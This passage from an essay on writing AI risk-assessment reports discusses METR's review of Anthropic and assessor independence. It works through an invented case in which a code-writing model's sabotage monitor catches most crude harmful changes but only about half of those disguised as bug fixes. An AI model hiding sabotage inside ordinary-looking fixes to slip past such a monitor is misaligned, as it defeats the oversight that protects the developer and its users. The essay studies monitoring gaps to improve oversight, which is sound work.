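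Assessors who disagree should say so in the report. METR attributed its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration to "most" of the team, which at least warned readers that it wasn't unanimous. The number of dissenters and their reasons would be more useful, because a dispute about one doubtful test has different implications from a dispute about the whole method. In a team of four, however, colleagues at the developer may guess who dissented, and someone who hopes to work there one day may prefer to stay quiet. (The August report also contains a review by Claude of Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing it, but a model's opinion of a report on the dangers of that developer's models isn't independent dissent.)

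Finally, readers should learn what evidence would reverse the conclusion. METR complained that Anthropic's pilot report didn't make clear which evidence was critical, and recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, so that surprises would stand out. METR also published the assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, though not Anthropic's answers. One was that no training had quietly reduced an ability that METR needed to measure. If readers later learn that such an assumption was false, they can tell that the old conclusion is in doubt without waiting a year for the next report. This is uncomfortable for the assessor, because everyone can see when the stated condition has come true.

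### A boilerplate paragraph and its replacement

Here is an invented paragraph about an invented model, Heron 3, which writes code inside the company that developed it:

> We evaluated the safety of Heron 3 using a comprehensive range of industry-standard and proprietary tests. Our work covered key safeguards, including the monitoring of AI agents. The developer cooperated fully and addressed the matters we raised. Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the safeguards did not operate as intended. As with all AI systems, some residual risk remains.

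The test is whether each sentence would be equally true of another model. All five would be:

| Sentence | Why it would fit another model | What the assessor could have written |
|---|---|---|
| "comprehensive range" of tests | Every assessor uses some mixture of tests | Which test mattered most |
| "key safeguards" | Most developers have safeguards and monitor their agents | What the monitor should catch |
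| "addressed the matters we raised" | Most developers fix something | What was wrong and whether the repair worked |
| "Nothing came to our attention" | It fits any model whose assessor was satisfied | How hard the assessor looked, and the results |
| "some residual risk remains" | It is true of everything | Which risk, and what would make it worse |

Like a critical audit matter, the replacement covers only one difficult part of the work. In order, its five paragraphs give the matter, why it was hard to judge, what the assessor did, what it found and what remains uncertain:

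> We examined whether the developer's automated monitor would catch Heron 3 if it tried to sabotage the company's code. The developer claims that the monitor catches more than 90% of harmful changes, and bases its low-risk rating on this figure. Nobody has seen Heron 3 attempt serious sabotage, so we invented the attempts. Heron 3 also makes about 300 accidental coding errors a week, and careful sabotage would look much like one of them. Over ten working days, we inserted 240 harmful changes into records of Heron 3's real work, half crude and half disguised as bug fixes. The monitor caught 114 of the 120 crude changes and 66 of the 120 disguised ones. In the developer's own test, nine out of ten changes were crude. After we reported this, the developer improved the monitor, which then caught 84 of 120 new disguised changes (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%). We agree that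 the risk is low, but mainly because people review all of Heron 3's code before the company uses it. One of our four assessors thinks human reviewers would miss most disguised changes, and would rate the risk as moderate. The monitor does not cover 15% of Heron 3's work, which we did not examine, and a real attempt might be more subtle than ours. We would withdraw our conclusion if the developer let Heron 3 put code into use without human review.

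Ten of these 13 sentences would be false, or at least unsupported, if the assessor pasted them into a report on another model. The other three could appear in many reports. The opening sentence is still worth keeping, because readers can compare two developers' monitors more easily if both assessors tested the same claim. The sentence about having to invent the attempts explains the test's design. The assessor should cut the last sentence, since it would be true of any test with invented sabotage, and could replace it with one that names a real gap, something like "We did not try sabotage spread over several small changes".

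A sentence can pass this test and still tell some readers nothing new. The sentence about the developer's 90% figure is specific to Heron 3, but anyone who has read the developer's risk report already knows it. It introduces the finding that follows. The developer's figure was accurate, but it mostly measured the easy cases. The monitor caught 95% of crude changes and 55% of disguised ones, so a test with nine crude changes for every disguised one gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55%, or 91%.

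A reader who trusted that figure would have expected the monitor to miss fewer than one in ten harmful changes. For disguised sabotage, the best estimate is now three in ten, even after the repair. The reader also learns that the low-risk conclusion depends on human reviewers, whom the assessor didn't test and whom one of its own members doubts. The boilerplate paragraph contains no false statement, but it would not have changed the reader's estimate.

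### Misuse, false precision and punished candour

**Help for attackers and competitors.** Publishing a list of the 36 disguised changes that Heron 3's improved monitor still missed would show attackers how to evade it. The assessor can give the list to the developer and publish only the totals. Readers then can't check whether the disguises were any good, but a second assessor could review the list and report on their quality. If the developer fixes a weakness, there is much less reason to keep it secret.

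Competitors are a more complicated problem because some copying is good. If a rival reads how Heron 3's developer improved its monitor and does the same, people are safer, which is the first benefit Cotra hopes for. Copying details of how to train a stronger model does not have this benefit. METR accepted Anthropic's redactions of such details in the pilot report, but persuaded the company to describe one kind of hidden evidence. The public report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4, without giving the number. Readers then at least know what sort of evidence supports a conclusion and where they would need to trust the assessor.

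The objection is much stronger when the withheld information is the main evidence, as it was in METR's assessment of research acceleration. A redaction statement can alert readers that this evidence is missing, but it can't replace it.

A reported number can look more exact than it is. The confidence interval of 61% to 77% accounts only for chance in which 120 disguised changes the assessor wrote. If real sabotage were much subtler, the monitor might catch 30% of it. A reader who remembers only "70%" could then be more confident and more mistaken than someone who read the boilerplate.

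The assessor should therefore report measured results separately from judgments about the real world, and give a wider range for the judgments. Replacing the numbers with vague words would be worse, because it would make the uncertainty harder to see. The chance of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, given how suddenly AI might start to improve itself. In that case an assessor might give only a very wide range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 over the next six months, and explain that it is a judgment, which would still be more informative than "very low".

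According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, which makes such insurance difficult to offer. They would welcome a numerical estimate of these risks, but they might put an assessor's rough guess into a pricing formula built for car accidents, which companies can check against millions of past claims.

**Punishment for candour.** Investors may have misread longer critical audit matters as bad news. Buyers could likewise prefer a competitor with the five-sentence paragraph to the developer of Heron 3. Regulators or large customers could reduce this risk by asking every developer for the same items. A missing catch rate would then look suspicious, and a rate of 70% might look good beside other developers' rates.

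The developer can also punish the assessor. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times their salary mid-evaluation and who also worries about not being invited back. The standard can do little about that worry, because a developer never has to explain why it chose someone else next time.

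METR wants good relations with developers, and this has affected what it publishes, but assessors differ in how much they have to lose. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten its existence. An assessor in that position can be blunt, though it would have less evidence to report if it lost access.

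Funding assessments from a source other than the developer would help, and the January proposal requires this from level 3 upwards. A law requiring every assessor to publish corrected issues, exclusions and dissent would also help, because a developer would gain less by replacing a candid assessor if the next one had to report the same things.
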